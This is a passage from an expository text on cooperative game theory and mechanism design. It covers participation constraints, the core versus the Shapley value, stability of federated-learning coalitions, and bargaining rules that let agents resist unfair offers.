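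Whether efficient trade requires a subsidy depends on when the traders must agree to participate. An earlier mechanism, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, achieves efficiency without a subsidy, but traders who already know their own values may expect to lose from it. In the uniform case, suppose the two traders cover the expected subsidy of 1/6 themselves, in equal shares. Before learning its value, each expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign. But if a seller then learns that its value is 1, it expects to lose 1/12, because no buyer values the object more. Any seller with a value above about 0.59 would refuse to take part.

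The result also requires values to be spread continuously over overlapping ranges. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works perfectly, because the two agree to trade in the only case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader whatever else the trader has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops this assumption and constructs an efficient mechanism that sometimes assigns the object by lottery.

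### Partners who each own a share

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the seller owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied the case where several people share ownership, like siblings who have inherited a farm that only one of them can run. They found that the partners can dissolve the partnership efficiently and voluntarily, without a subsidy, as long as no one's share is too large.

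Two partners again value the whole farm between 0 and 1. One owns a share r and the other owns the rest. Giving the farm to whoever values it more again creates an average gain of 1/6 over leaving the shares as they are. But keeping both partners honest and willing now requires a gain of 1/12 + (r − 1/2)². For a sole owner, with r = 1, this is 1/3, the same as for the buyer and seller. For equal partners it is only 1/12, half of what the buyout creates. The required gain equals the gain from the buyout at r ≈ 0.79, so the larger partner can own up to 79%. This limit rises to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

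Equal shares help because a seller gains by exaggerating the farm's value and a buyer gains by understating it. Someone who owns half the farm doesn't know whether they will buy or sell, so neither lie is very attractive.

Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that achieves this. Two equal partners each submit a bid, and the higher bidder takes the farm and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays 0.24 for a half share that was worth 0.2 to its owner. But if the values are 0.9 and 0.8, the payment is only 0.085, and the second partner gives up a half share that it valued at 0.4. The auction meets the interim constraint, and the second partner was right to take part because it expected to gain about 0.09. But the auction fails the ex post constraint,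 because that partner would back out if it could do so after seeing the bids.

A proposal by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery prompted the work. A lottery creates a sole owner, who faces Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem when reselling. Cramton and colleagues argued that the applicants would do better to form a cartel, own the licence jointly and bid for it among themselves.

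This comes close to a proof that equality makes cooperation possible, but the equality is in what the partners own before the deal, not in how they divide the gains. An ownership split of 79–21 is equal enough. When two equal partners arrange a buyout, half of the gains are needed to give them a reason to be honest. They could agree in advance to give all of the other half to one of them, and both would still have a reason to join.

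### Goods that outsiders also enjoy

Someone who refuses to help pay for cleaner air still breathes it, whereas a trader who stays at home gets nothing from other people's trades. The outside option for a public good like clean air therefore depends on who else joins. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) shows that, as a result, mechanisms that economists had thought solved the free-rider problem can fail when participation is voluntary.

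In one example, two agents have 3 and 4 units of money. Each agent's payoff is the money it keeps plus its benefit from the public good, which is 2 ln y for agent 1 and 3 ln y for agent 2, where y is the total spent on the good. A Lindahl mechanism charges each participant a price equal to what an extra unit of the good is worth to it. If both join, agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 pays 3, so y is 5. If only one joins, it pays the same amount and provides the good alone.

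| Who joins | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only agent 2 | 5.20 | 4.30 |
| Only agent 1 | 2.39 | 6.08 |

Each agent does better by staying out when the other joins, although their total payoff is highest when both join. The usual participation constraint does not capture this because it compares joining with having no public good, as if one agent's refusal made everyone else give up. Healy (2004) reports that the earlier theorists Green and Laffont therefore justified the constraint on the grounds that each agent has a natural right to what it started with. On that reading, the constraint describes what a planner owes people and does not predict what they will do.

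The incentive to stay out gets stronger in larger groups. Suppose one of 100 identical agents is deciding whether to join a scheme that all the others would join. It has reason to join only if it expects that staying out would keep at least 63 of them away, and few people could believe their absence would have that effect.

The terms these agents refuse are fair by a respectable standard, since each pays according to its own benefit. They refuse because they do better by staying out. Making the terms more equal would not address this. A planner would do better to exclude outsiders from the good, where possible, or to make each participant's contribution essential. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that efficient participation can be an equilibrium when the good is all-or-nothing, like a bridge. An agent whose contribution is needed to build the bridge cannot stay out and still use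 it.

People don't always behave as the model predicts. In *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato (1999) paired subjects in Japan and the United States. Subjects decided whether to take part, then learned their partner's decision before contributing. Japanese subjects were more likely to act spitefully in the early rounds, even though nobody met the same partner twice. Their contributions eventually became more efficient than the Americans', probably because spite made staying out less profitable.

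### Large groups that need everyone's consent

Requiring unanimity removes the temptation to stay out and enjoy the good anyway, since a single refusal stops the project, but it makes the cost hard to divide. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering a flood barrier that would cost 25 per resident. Each resident's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the total benefit is almost certainly about twice the cost. If the planner charges everyone 25, about a quarter of the residents would pay more than they gain, and any of them can veto the barrier. If the planner charges people according to the benefit they report, they will report very little, because one answer in 1,000 hardly ever decides whether the town builds.

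Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove under mild conditions that when everyone has to agree and the agents' values are private and independent, the probability that the group goes ahead with an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, the probability falls to zero even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

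*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extends the result to people who know something about their neighbours' values, if the mechanism treats everyone anonymously. Those who would gain understate their gains, those who would lose exaggerate their losses, and in a large group neither side risks much by doing so. The group then either stays close to the status quo or forces the change on some members against their interests. In the paper's most striking example, landowners above the same American oil field generally agreed that it was efficient to run it as a single unit, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully under such arrangements.

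Adding participants has the opposite effect in markets. Cramton and colleagues show that efficient voluntary trade becomes possible in the uniform case with two sellers and two buyers instead of one of each, if the traders can use more than one object. In a large market, traders gain little by lying because a lie barely moves the price. People deciding on a shared project, however, risk little by lying when the group is large, since one lie barely affects the decision.

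Unanimity is an extreme requirement, and many joint efforts need only a minimum number of people. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, model individuals who can wait to see who else commits before committing themselves. In their model, small groups may gather some of the commitments they need and then stall, while large groups either succeed immediately or never succeed.

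### Agents who can leave at any step

Everyone so far decides once whether to take part. A driver on a ride-hailing app decides again after every ride. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Planning with Participation Constraints*, model this with a planner who chooses every action and an agent whose only power is to quit. Each action gives the planner one reward and the agent another, then leads, possibly at random, to a new state. The planner commits to a policy in advance and maximises only its own total reward. The constraint is

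u(h, s) ≥ 0 for every history h and every state s,

where u(h, s) is the agent's expected onward utility: the total reward it can still expect from state s, given what has happened so far. The outside option counts as 0.

An agent is offered two jobs, each with two steps. The first job gives it −1 and then +2. The agent expects a total of 1 at the start and 2 after the first step, so it stays throughout. The second job gives +2 and then −1. The agent again expects a total of 1 at the start, but after the first step it expects −1, so it takes the 2 and leaves. A planner who checked only the total would think the jobs equally attractive. To get the second step of the second job done, the planner has to postpone part of the reward, for instance by giving +1 and then 0.

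Postponing rewards protects the planner but leaves the agent exposed to broken promises. Once the agent has taken the −1, the planner could cut the promised 2 to 0, and the agent would have no reason to leave, even though it would end up worse off than if it had never joined. The model rules this out by assuming that the planner keeps its commitments. If agents doubt that, they will refuse the first job, even though its terms would have benefited them.

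In ordinary planning problems, called Markov decision processes, the planner can work backwards from the last step to find a best policy that uses neither chance nor memory. When the agent may quit, the planner may need both. Suppose a hard task is worth 10 to the planner and −2 to the agent, while an easy one is worth 0 and +1. The agent quits if it always gets the hard task, and the planner gains nothing by always assigning the easy one. If the planner assigns the hard task with probability 1/3, the agent expects 0 and stays, and the planner gets 3.33 on average. This works only if the agent must decide whether to stay before it sees which task it has been given. Otherwise it will refuse the hard task unless something good follows, such as two easy tasks. The planner then has to remember which agents have just finished a hard task, because it owes easy tasks only to them.

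This makes the planner's problem look very hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues get around this by working backwards to calculate, for each state, the most the planner can get for each amount it might promise the agent. They discard promises below zero. Their algorithm finds a policy within any chosen margin ε of the best one, in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/ε. They also give an exact algorithm, but it can take exponential time except in special cases, such as when the number of steps is fixed.

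*Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) then gave the first exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any finite number of steps. For processes that continue indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, its method finds a policy within ε of the best in time polynomial in log(1/ε), so extra precision adds little computing time. All of these algorithms assume that the planner knows what each action is worth to the agent. If the planner has to elicit private information from the agent, even getting close to the best policy can be computationally hard.

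The model fits a driver who accepts a poor ride in return for priority on better ones, or a job applicant who will drop out if the employer sets too many tests. The participation constraint also applies to contracts that learning agents may decline.

### Why the constraint allows very unequal shares

Every version of the participation constraint is the minimal claim written as a formula. It doesn't depend on what anyone else gets, so B's 5% of the surplus at t = 1.8 is enough. A self-interested planner will often give an agent only the minimum the constraint allows, as in the example with hard and easy tasks, where the planner gets 3.33 and the agent gets 0 but has no reason to leave.

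Private information protects agents better than the right to refuse does. Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls all trade between the buyer and the seller. In the uniform case, the broker's most profitable policy is to offer the seller the buyer's value minus 1/2 and charge the buyer the seller's value plus 1/2. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Total gains fall to 1/12, half of what efficient trade would yield. The broker keeps half of that, and the buyer and seller get 1/48 each on average. A seller whose value is above 1/2 gains nothing. One with a value of 0.1 expects to gain 0.08, but only because the broker can't distinguish that seller from those with higher values. If the broker knew both values, it could take all the gains from trade, and neither trader would have a reason to refuse.

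The planner can also satisfy the constraint by making the outside option worse. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* discusses cable companies that charge customers a fee for leaving in the first months of a contract. The fee makes people less willing to sign up, but once they have signed, the company can give them less without losing them. That they stay is therefore weak evidence that they like the terms. The constraint also does not stop several agents from leaving together when each would lose by leaving alone.

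The refusal claim is consistent with all of this, because the constraint applies to whatever the agent cares about, which economists usually assume is money. If B dislikes being far behind A so much that it would rather have 1 alone than 1.2 alongside A's 4.8, the constraint fails at t = 1.8 as well as at t = 2.2. A planner who measured only money would expect B to accept at t = 1.8.

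## When a fair division holds a coalition together and when it does not

Agents who leave a group together can go on cooperating among themselves. Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can earn and how they might divide it, covers this case. It also allows a clean test of the precondition claim, because it defines stability without reference to fairness. In theory, paying members by contribution holds some groups together and breaks others up, and many groups are stable when members are paid in other ways.

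### What agents contribute and what they can insist on

A coalition is any set of agents, and its value v(C) is the most its members can earn together without anyone else's help. In the running example, v(A) and v(B) are 1 and v(A, B) is 6. Let N be the whole group and x_i agent i's payoff. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

Σ x_i over everyone in N = v(N)

Σ x_i over the members of C ≥ v(C), for every coalition C

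If the second condition fails for some coalition, its members can leave, earn v(C) and all be better off. A single agent counts as a coalition, so the core includes the participation constraint. With two agents, the core adds nothing to that constraint. Every transfer from −2 to 2 is in the core of the running example, including t = 1.8, which leaves B with 5% of the surplus. Under this definition of stability, the precondition claim already fails for two agents. In larger groups, though, agents have more ways to leave, which might make the terms fairer.

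The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the best-known rule for paying agents by contribution. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ over coalitions C containing i of [(c − 1)!(n − c)!/n!] × [v(C) − v(C without i)]

Here n is the number of agents and c is the number in C. The first bracket is the probability that the agents arriving before i are exactly the other members of C. In the running example, A adds 1 if it arrives first and 5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.

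*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), a paper on paying creators for their part in AI-generated content, lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The shares add up to exactly the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, and adding an agent who contributes nothing leaves the others' shares unchanged. The fourth property, linearity, means that if the values of two projects are added together, each agent gets the sum of its shares in the two. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts the Shapley value, which reflects what an agent contributes on average, with the core, which reflects what the agent can insist on.

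### The glove game

Suppose L owns a left glove, while R1 and R2 each own a right one. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. A coalition therefore earns 1 if it includes L and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

| Order of arrival | L adds | R1 adds | R2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R1, R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L, R2, R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R1, L, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, R2, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
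| R2, L, R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, R1, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Under this division, L and R1 together get 5/6, but they could sell a pair without R2 and get 1. If they leave and split the extra 1/6 equally, L gets 3/4, R1 gets 1/4 and R2 gets nothing. L could do the same with R2. R1 and R2 cannot gain by leaving together, because two right gloves are worth nothing.

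To stop L and R1 from leaving together, a division must give them at least 1 between them. There is only 1 to divide, so R2 must get 0. By the same argument for L and R2, R1 must also get 0, so the only division in the core is (1, 0, 0). Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, give the general rule for games in which every coalition earns either 1 or 0 and adding members never reduces what a coalition earns. Divisions in the core share everything among the veto agents, meaning those without whom no coalition can earn anything. L is the only veto agent here.

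So paying by contribution is unstable in this game, and the one stable division, (1, 0, 0), gives two useful agents nothing. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard. The division treats R1 and R2 alike, and it matches the price a competitive market would set, which is the benchmark in Wertheimer's test for exploitation. Even with 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right ones, the only core division gives each left-glove owner 1 and each right-glove owner 0.

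R1 and R2 could try to improve their position by agreeing to sell only as a bloc. If the bloc and L then split the 1 equally, R1 and R2 get 1/4 each. But L could offer R1 0.4 to break the agreement and keep 0.6, so the bloc needs a way to enforce the agreement.

If R1 looks ahead, it might keep its 1/6 under the Shapley division rather than leave with L for 1/4. Once R1 and L have left, R2 has nothing to lose and can offer L a better deal, which could leave R1 with nothing. The definition of the core does not cover what happens after a group leaves, so a division can count as unstable even when cautious agents would stick with it.

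### A fair division that nobody has to accept

In the three-player majority game, three agents divide 1. Any two can take the whole amount, but one alone gets nothing. The agents are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them 1/3 each. Any two then have 2/3 between them and could leave with 1/2 each. The agent left out can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, and the new outsider can then make a better offer.

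No other division satisfies all three pairs either. That would require x_1 + x_2, x_1 + x_3 and x_2 + x_3 each to be at least 1. Adding these sums counts each agent's share twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty. Resentment of unfair terms can't explain a break-up here, because the pair that leaves gives up an equal division for an unequal one.

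Many groups fall between these two cases. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives an example in which agents 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone. Agents 1 and 2 together earn 40, agents 1 and 3 earn 69, and agents 2 and 3 earn 66. Stability depends on z, the amount all three earn together.

| Value of z | Is any division in the core? | Is the Shapley value in the core? |
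|---|---|---|
| Below 91 | No | No |
| From 91 to just under 97 | Yes | No |
| 97 or more | Yes | Yes |

When the whole group earns z = 94, the Shapley value gives the three agents (30, 23.5, 40.5). Agents 2 and 3 together get 64 but could earn 66 by leaving. A planner could keep everyone by paying (27, 24, 43) instead, but agent 1 would then get less than its average contribution. This conflict disappears when the group earns a little more.

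Dehez and Pacini also calculate how common the conflict is among three-agent games in which merging separate coalitions never lowers their total value and some division is stable. If all such games are equally likely, the Shapley value is stable in 64% of them and unstable in the other 36%. Real groups are not random draws from that set, so these figures don't estimate how often the conflict arises in practice, but they do show that the glove game isn't a rare exception.

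### When larger groups get more from each member

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. The glove game is not convex, because R1 adds 1 when it joins L but nothing when it joins L and R2. The example with z becomes convex at z = 115. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points, so it lies in the core.

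Suppose the agents in a convex game arrive in some order and each gets the value it adds. The members of any coalition C then get at least what they would have added if only they had been arriving, and those amounts add up to v(C), so C has no reason to leave. This holds for every order, so each order gives a division in the core, and the average of these divisions is also in the core.

But a stable division still doesn't have to be fair. Suppose three identical agents earn nothing alone, 0.4 in any pair and 1 all together. This game is convex, and giving each agent 1/3 is stable because no agent or pair can do better by leaving. The division (0.6, 0.4, 0) is also stable, since every pair gets at least 0.4. Yet the third agent gets nothing despite contributing as much as the others.

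When agents are identical, an equal division is stable whenever any division is. In the example just given, the equal division is stable as long as a pair earns no more than 2/3. Fairness and stability conflict in the glove game because some agents are easier to replace than others.

*A Coalitional Stable and Fair Reward Allocation for Dynamic Virtual Power Plants* (2026) proposes a payment rule for small energy producers that act together as one power plant. The rule pays them their Shapley values if the game is convex. Otherwise it uses the nucleolus, a division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core isn't empty. According to the paper, using the nucleolus gives up some fairness to keep the group together.

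### Paying a group to stay together

If no division is stable, an outsider who wants the group to continue can add money. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest payment, made only if everyone stays, that gives the game a non-empty core. In the majority game it is 1/2. The three agents then have 1.5 to divide and can take 1/2 each, so every pair already has the 1 it could earn by leaving.

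Larger groups can cost much more to hold together. Bachrach and colleagues prove that when merging coalitions never lowers their total value, the cost is at most √n − 1 times what the whole group of n agents earns, and that some large games come close to this limit. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times the group's earnings.

In the glove game the cost is 0, because (1, 0, 0) is already stable. An outsider who also wanted R1 and R2 to keep their 1/6 each would have to pay 1/6, all of it to L, who was already the best paid. L and R1 need 1 between them to stay, so L must get 5/6 instead of 2/3.

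### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, imagine hospitals that each estimate how well a procedure works and then combine their estimates. A larger federation averages out more of the noise. But the procedure may work differently at different hospitals, so a shared estimate can be wrong for each of them. If M hospitals have n samples each, the expected squared error is

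μ/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M

where μ is the average noise in one sample and σ² measures how much the true values differ between hospitals. Adding members lowers this error if n is below μ/σ² and raises it if n is above. Donahue and Kleinberg use μ = 10 and σ² = 1, so the threshold is 10 samples. Three hospitals with 5 samples each have an error of 2 alone and 1.3 together, so they all join. With 25 samples each, they have 0.4 alone and 0.8 together, and all stay out.

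Things get more complicated when a and b have 5 samples each and c has 25.

| Who works together | Error for a | Error for b | Error for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| b and c | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Everyone in the full federation receives the same model, yet all three would be better off if c left. Hospital c would most like to work with just one of the small hospitals, but the small ones, a and b, prefer each other. The only stable arrangement has a and b together and c alone. The federation splits because one model doesn't suit all three, not because of how a surplus is shared.

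Donahue and Kleinberg then let each hospital mix the shared model with its own. In their example, three hospitals have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. No hospital gains by leaving on its own, but the three small ones can reduce their error from 0.280 to 0.278 by leaving together. That small gain makes the federation unstable by the definition of the core, although even slight effort to reorganise would outweigh it.

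If each hospital can instead choose how much weight to put on every other hospital's model, the full federation is always stable, because a hospital can give unhelpful partners a weight of zero. In the same example, the small hospitals' error falls by 19% compared with working alone, from 0.333 to 0.269. The large hospital supplies 77% of the data, but its error falls by only about 2%, from 0.0333 to 0.0325. Someone who thinks benefits should follow contribution might call this unfair to the large hospital, but it has no reason to leave. This assumes hospitals care only about their own errors. Competing firms might also care how much they help each other.

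### Fair shares of something that can be copied

A federation can give every member a full copy of its model, whereas money paid to one member can't also go to another. It can also reserve the best version for the members who contributed most. Suppose a model trained only on one hospital's data is worth 6 to that hospital, a model trained only on a second hospital's data is worth 9 to the second, and a model trained on both is worth 10.

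| Rule | First hospital gets | Second hospital gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 6 | 9 |
| Both get the full model | 10 | 10 |
| Rewards proportional to Shapley values | 5.4 | 10 |
| Each benefits equally from the other | 7 | 10 |

The Shapley values are 3.5 and 6.5. A proportional rule gives the second hospital, which contributes more, the full model and the first a model worth 10 × 3.5/6.5, or about 5.4, so the first hospital leaves. An earlier scheme by Sim and colleagues raises the ratio 3.5/6.5 to a power ρ between 0 and 1. In this example, the first hospital stays only if ρ is at most about 0.82. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) measures contributions differently but also needs an upper limit on ρ, both to keep individuals in and to keep the whole group stable. Under these schemes, members leave if rewards follow contributions too closely.

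The last row of the table uses a rule from Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*. Their incentive axioms say that rewards are never negative, that no member gets more than the coalition's data are worth, and that at least one member gets that full value. Members also get at least what they would have alone, and outsiders get exactly that. Four of their fairness axioms are close to familiar ones: useless data earn nothing, equal contributors get equal rewards, more useful data earn more, and a member whose data improve the coalition's result gets a better reward. The fifth, balanced reciprocity, is the central one. If M_i(C) is i's reward in coalition C, then for any members i and j,

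M_i(C) − M_i(C without j) = M_j(C) − M_j(C without i)

In the example, each hospital gains 1 from the other's participation. Filter and colleagues prove that if adding data never lowers a coalition's value, exactly one rule satisfies all these axioms. In another example, three members have data worth 1, 2 and 3, and these values add up when the data are combined. The rule gives the members 3, 5 and 6, while the proportional Shapley rule gives them 2, 4 and 6. Under the proportional rule, the third member gains 1 from the first one's presence, but the first gains only 0.5 from the third's.

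Together, the axioms imply that no group can leave and make all its members better off, although none of the axioms concerns groups that leave. Some member k gets the full value of everyone's data, so k can't gain by leaving. By reciprocity, the others gain as much from k's presence as k gains from theirs. That gain is never negative, so losing k can't help them. The same argument then applies to whoever would get the most without k, and so on down to the smallest group.

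However, a group may be able to help some of its members by leaving, without hurting the rest. In a version of the glove game, suppose L holds medical images and R1 and R2 hold identical sets of labels for them. A model trained on images and labels together is worth 1, and either alone is worth nothing. The reciprocity rule gives L the full value and R1 and R2 nothing. With R2 already in, L gains nothing from R1, so the rule does not allow R1 to gain anything from L. These are the same shares as in the core of the original game, but here they follow from a fairness axiom, even though R1 and R2 could have the model without reducing L's share. If L left with R1, both could have the full model. L would be no better off, but a small payment from R1 could persuade it to go.

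Members may also want to keep newcomers out. In one of Filter and colleagues' examples, a member's reward falls from 7 to 5 when someone with similar data joins, because the others no longer need that member as much.

If every member received the full model, no group would gain by leaving the federation, since no smaller group can train a better one. But then a member that had contributed enough to join would get the same model whether or not it contributed more. If collecting or cleaning data is costly, members will be tempted to hold some back, so the planner has to weigh the risk that members leave against the risk that they contribute less.

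### Who leaves a federation

*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) models agents that decide at every stage whether to stay in or leave, without looking ahead. Agents have reason to stay if the true average of their data is close to the participants' overall average. In equilibrium, a fixed number of agents take part, and they are neighbours when all agents are ranked by their true averages. The others stay out because the shared model fits their data badly, much as with the hospitals in Donahue and Kleinberg's work.

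*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) looks for tipping points beyond which one departure sets off others ("domino exits"). *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) allows for several smaller federations and examines whether a designer can afford payments that keep each of them stable. It counts a federation as stable if no participant can gain by moving alone to another federation or working by itself, so its test doesn't cover participants who move together. Equal division in the majority game passes this test because a single agent that leaves gets nothing.

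*Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) does consider groups. It uses the least core, the set of divisions that minimise the most any subgroup could gain by leaving, and applies it to organisations that jointly train software to detect network intrusions. The paper presents this as a way to ensure that nobody has an incentive to break away, but that holds only if the core isn't empty. In the majority game, where the core is empty, the least core gives each agent 1/3, and every pair could still gain 1/3 between them by leaving.

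*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* also chooses the least core over the Shapley value, to avoid underpaying any group of creators. According to the paper, the most equal division in the least core keeps all of the Shapley value's properties except linearity. Linearity helps keep accounts consistent, but losing it might not matter much to someone who cares about fairness.

Stability becomes hard to check as a federation grows, because even 30 members can form more than a billion coalitions. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025), which studies agents that swap data to train separate models, cites a proof that finding a core outcome can be computationally hard. A federation may therefore stay together under an unstable division because nobody has found the group that would gain by leaving.

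## Why refusing a profitable offer can pay

In the glove game, L and R1 broke away because they could earn more without R2. B can't gain by refusing at t = 1.8, since it gets 1.2 by joining and 1 by staying out. But if A knew beforehand that B would turn down 1.2, A would do better to ask for a smaller transfer. B could therefore earn more with a policy of refusing such offers than by accepting everything, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

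It is hard to make a threat to refuse believable. In an ultimatum game with 10 to divide, suppose the responder announces that it will reject anything below 5, and the proposer offers 2 anyway. The responder must then choose between 2 and nothing. If it cares only about money, it accepts, and a proposer who expects this ignores the announcement. Game theorists call this a commitment problem because the responder would gain by binding itself to a plan that it will later want to drop. The standard prediction for the game, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, assumes that players can't bind themselves, so the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder takes it. If the responder could bind itself to reject anything below 5, the proposer's best offer would be 5.

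People can partly bind themselves by staking their reputation, and a program can bind itself by letting others read its code. Gauthier's narrow compliance also requires this kind of commitment.

### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs, here called X and Y, that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose Y offers to cooperate in only three rounds if X cooperates in all four. If X accepts, it gets 9 and Y gets 14. Yudkowsky thinks X should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because a program that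 accepts such terms can expect the same offer from everyone who reads its code.

However, Y may sincerely believe that 11 for X and 13 for Y is fair, while X believes that 12 each is fair. If both hold out, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky proposes that X accept terms it considers unfair, but only if Y gets less than it would have under X's idea of a fair deal. X could settle for 10 if Y gets 11, because Y would have got 12 from an equal split. Y then gains nothing by pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness. In practice, each program would list increasingly unfair terms that are also increasingly bad for the other side, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and the two would look for terms that both could accept.

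Yudkowsky adds that X has to consider Y's other opportunities. Selling Y half as many goods at an unfairly low price does not penalise Y if Y can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each program gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here X would get 11 and Y would get 12. But a program's payoff then doesn't depend on what it says the other deserves, so a slightly spiteful program can lower the other's payoff without reducing its own. Another commenter, who called such programs "pirates", preferred Yudkowsky's version because even a tiny penalty for unfair demands deters them.

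### Refusing some of the time

X can also penalise Y by leaving acceptance to chance. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post suggests that X accept a deal giving 11 to itself and 13 to Y with 80% probability, and otherwise defect throughout. Y then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by agreeing to equal terms. If X accepts slightly less often, Y does better by agreeing to equal terms.

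In the ultimatum game with 10 to divide, a responder who considers 5 fair can accept any lower offer x with a probability just under 5/(10 − x). If the offer is 2, the proposer keeps 8 with a probability just under 5/8, and so expects slightly less than 5.

| Offer | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Cost to responder, compared with always accepting |
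|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

An offer of 2 is worth about 1.25 to this responder, compared with 2 to a responder who accepts everything and 0 to one who always rejects offers below 5. In the running example, B can limit A to the equal payoff of 3 by accepting t = 1.8 slightly less than 53% of the time. B loses less than 0.1 on average by doing this, because each refusal loses it only 0.2.

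Whether the policy earns the responder more depends on how many proposers know about it. Suppose some proposers learn the responder's policy and make the offer that suits them best, while the rest always offer 2. Informed proposers offer 5 to a responder who refuses some of the time and next to nothing to one who accepts everything. Refusing some of the time earns more than accepting everything if more than about 13% of proposers are informed, whereas rejecting every offer below 5 earns more only above about 29%. If no proposer is informed, refusing loses money.

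The policy is also less effective when some other responders accept any offer. If a tenth of responders do, the rest must accept an offer of 2 less than about 58% of the time, instead of 62.5%, to keep the proposer's average gain from it below 5. If more than 62.5% of responders accept any offer, the proposer averages more than 5 by offering 2, even if everyone else rejects it. This is a version of Kraus and Coleman's objection to Gauthier.

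The responder also has to know how much the proposer would lose from a rejection. If the proposer can get 3 elsewhere after a rejection, and the responder accepts an offer of 2 with probability 5/8, the proposer can expect about 6.1, so unfair offers become profitable again. To prevent this, the responder would have to accept such offers less than 40% of the time.

Randomising does not solve the commitment problem either. When the draw comes up "reject", the responder would still gain by accepting. A program that others can inspect will follow the draw, but a person might be tempted to draw again.

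Agents can also use the policy to enforce any standard of fairness, even an unreasonable one. A responder who thinks it deserves 7 can accept any lower offer x with probability just under 3/(10 − x), and a proposer who knows this does best to offer 7.

### Terms that neither side counts as exploitation

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure called nonexploited bargaining. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in everyone's fair set. From these it picks one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that none of the others would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If several qualify, it picks one arbitrarily.

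The fair sets might not overlap, so the procedure restricts which sets a player may have. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one response that leads to an outcome it considers fair, and the set of such responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with what the others do. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every player's fair set. Choosing the shared outcomes that are best for one player, then the best of those for the next player, and so on, yields a Pareto-optimal one.

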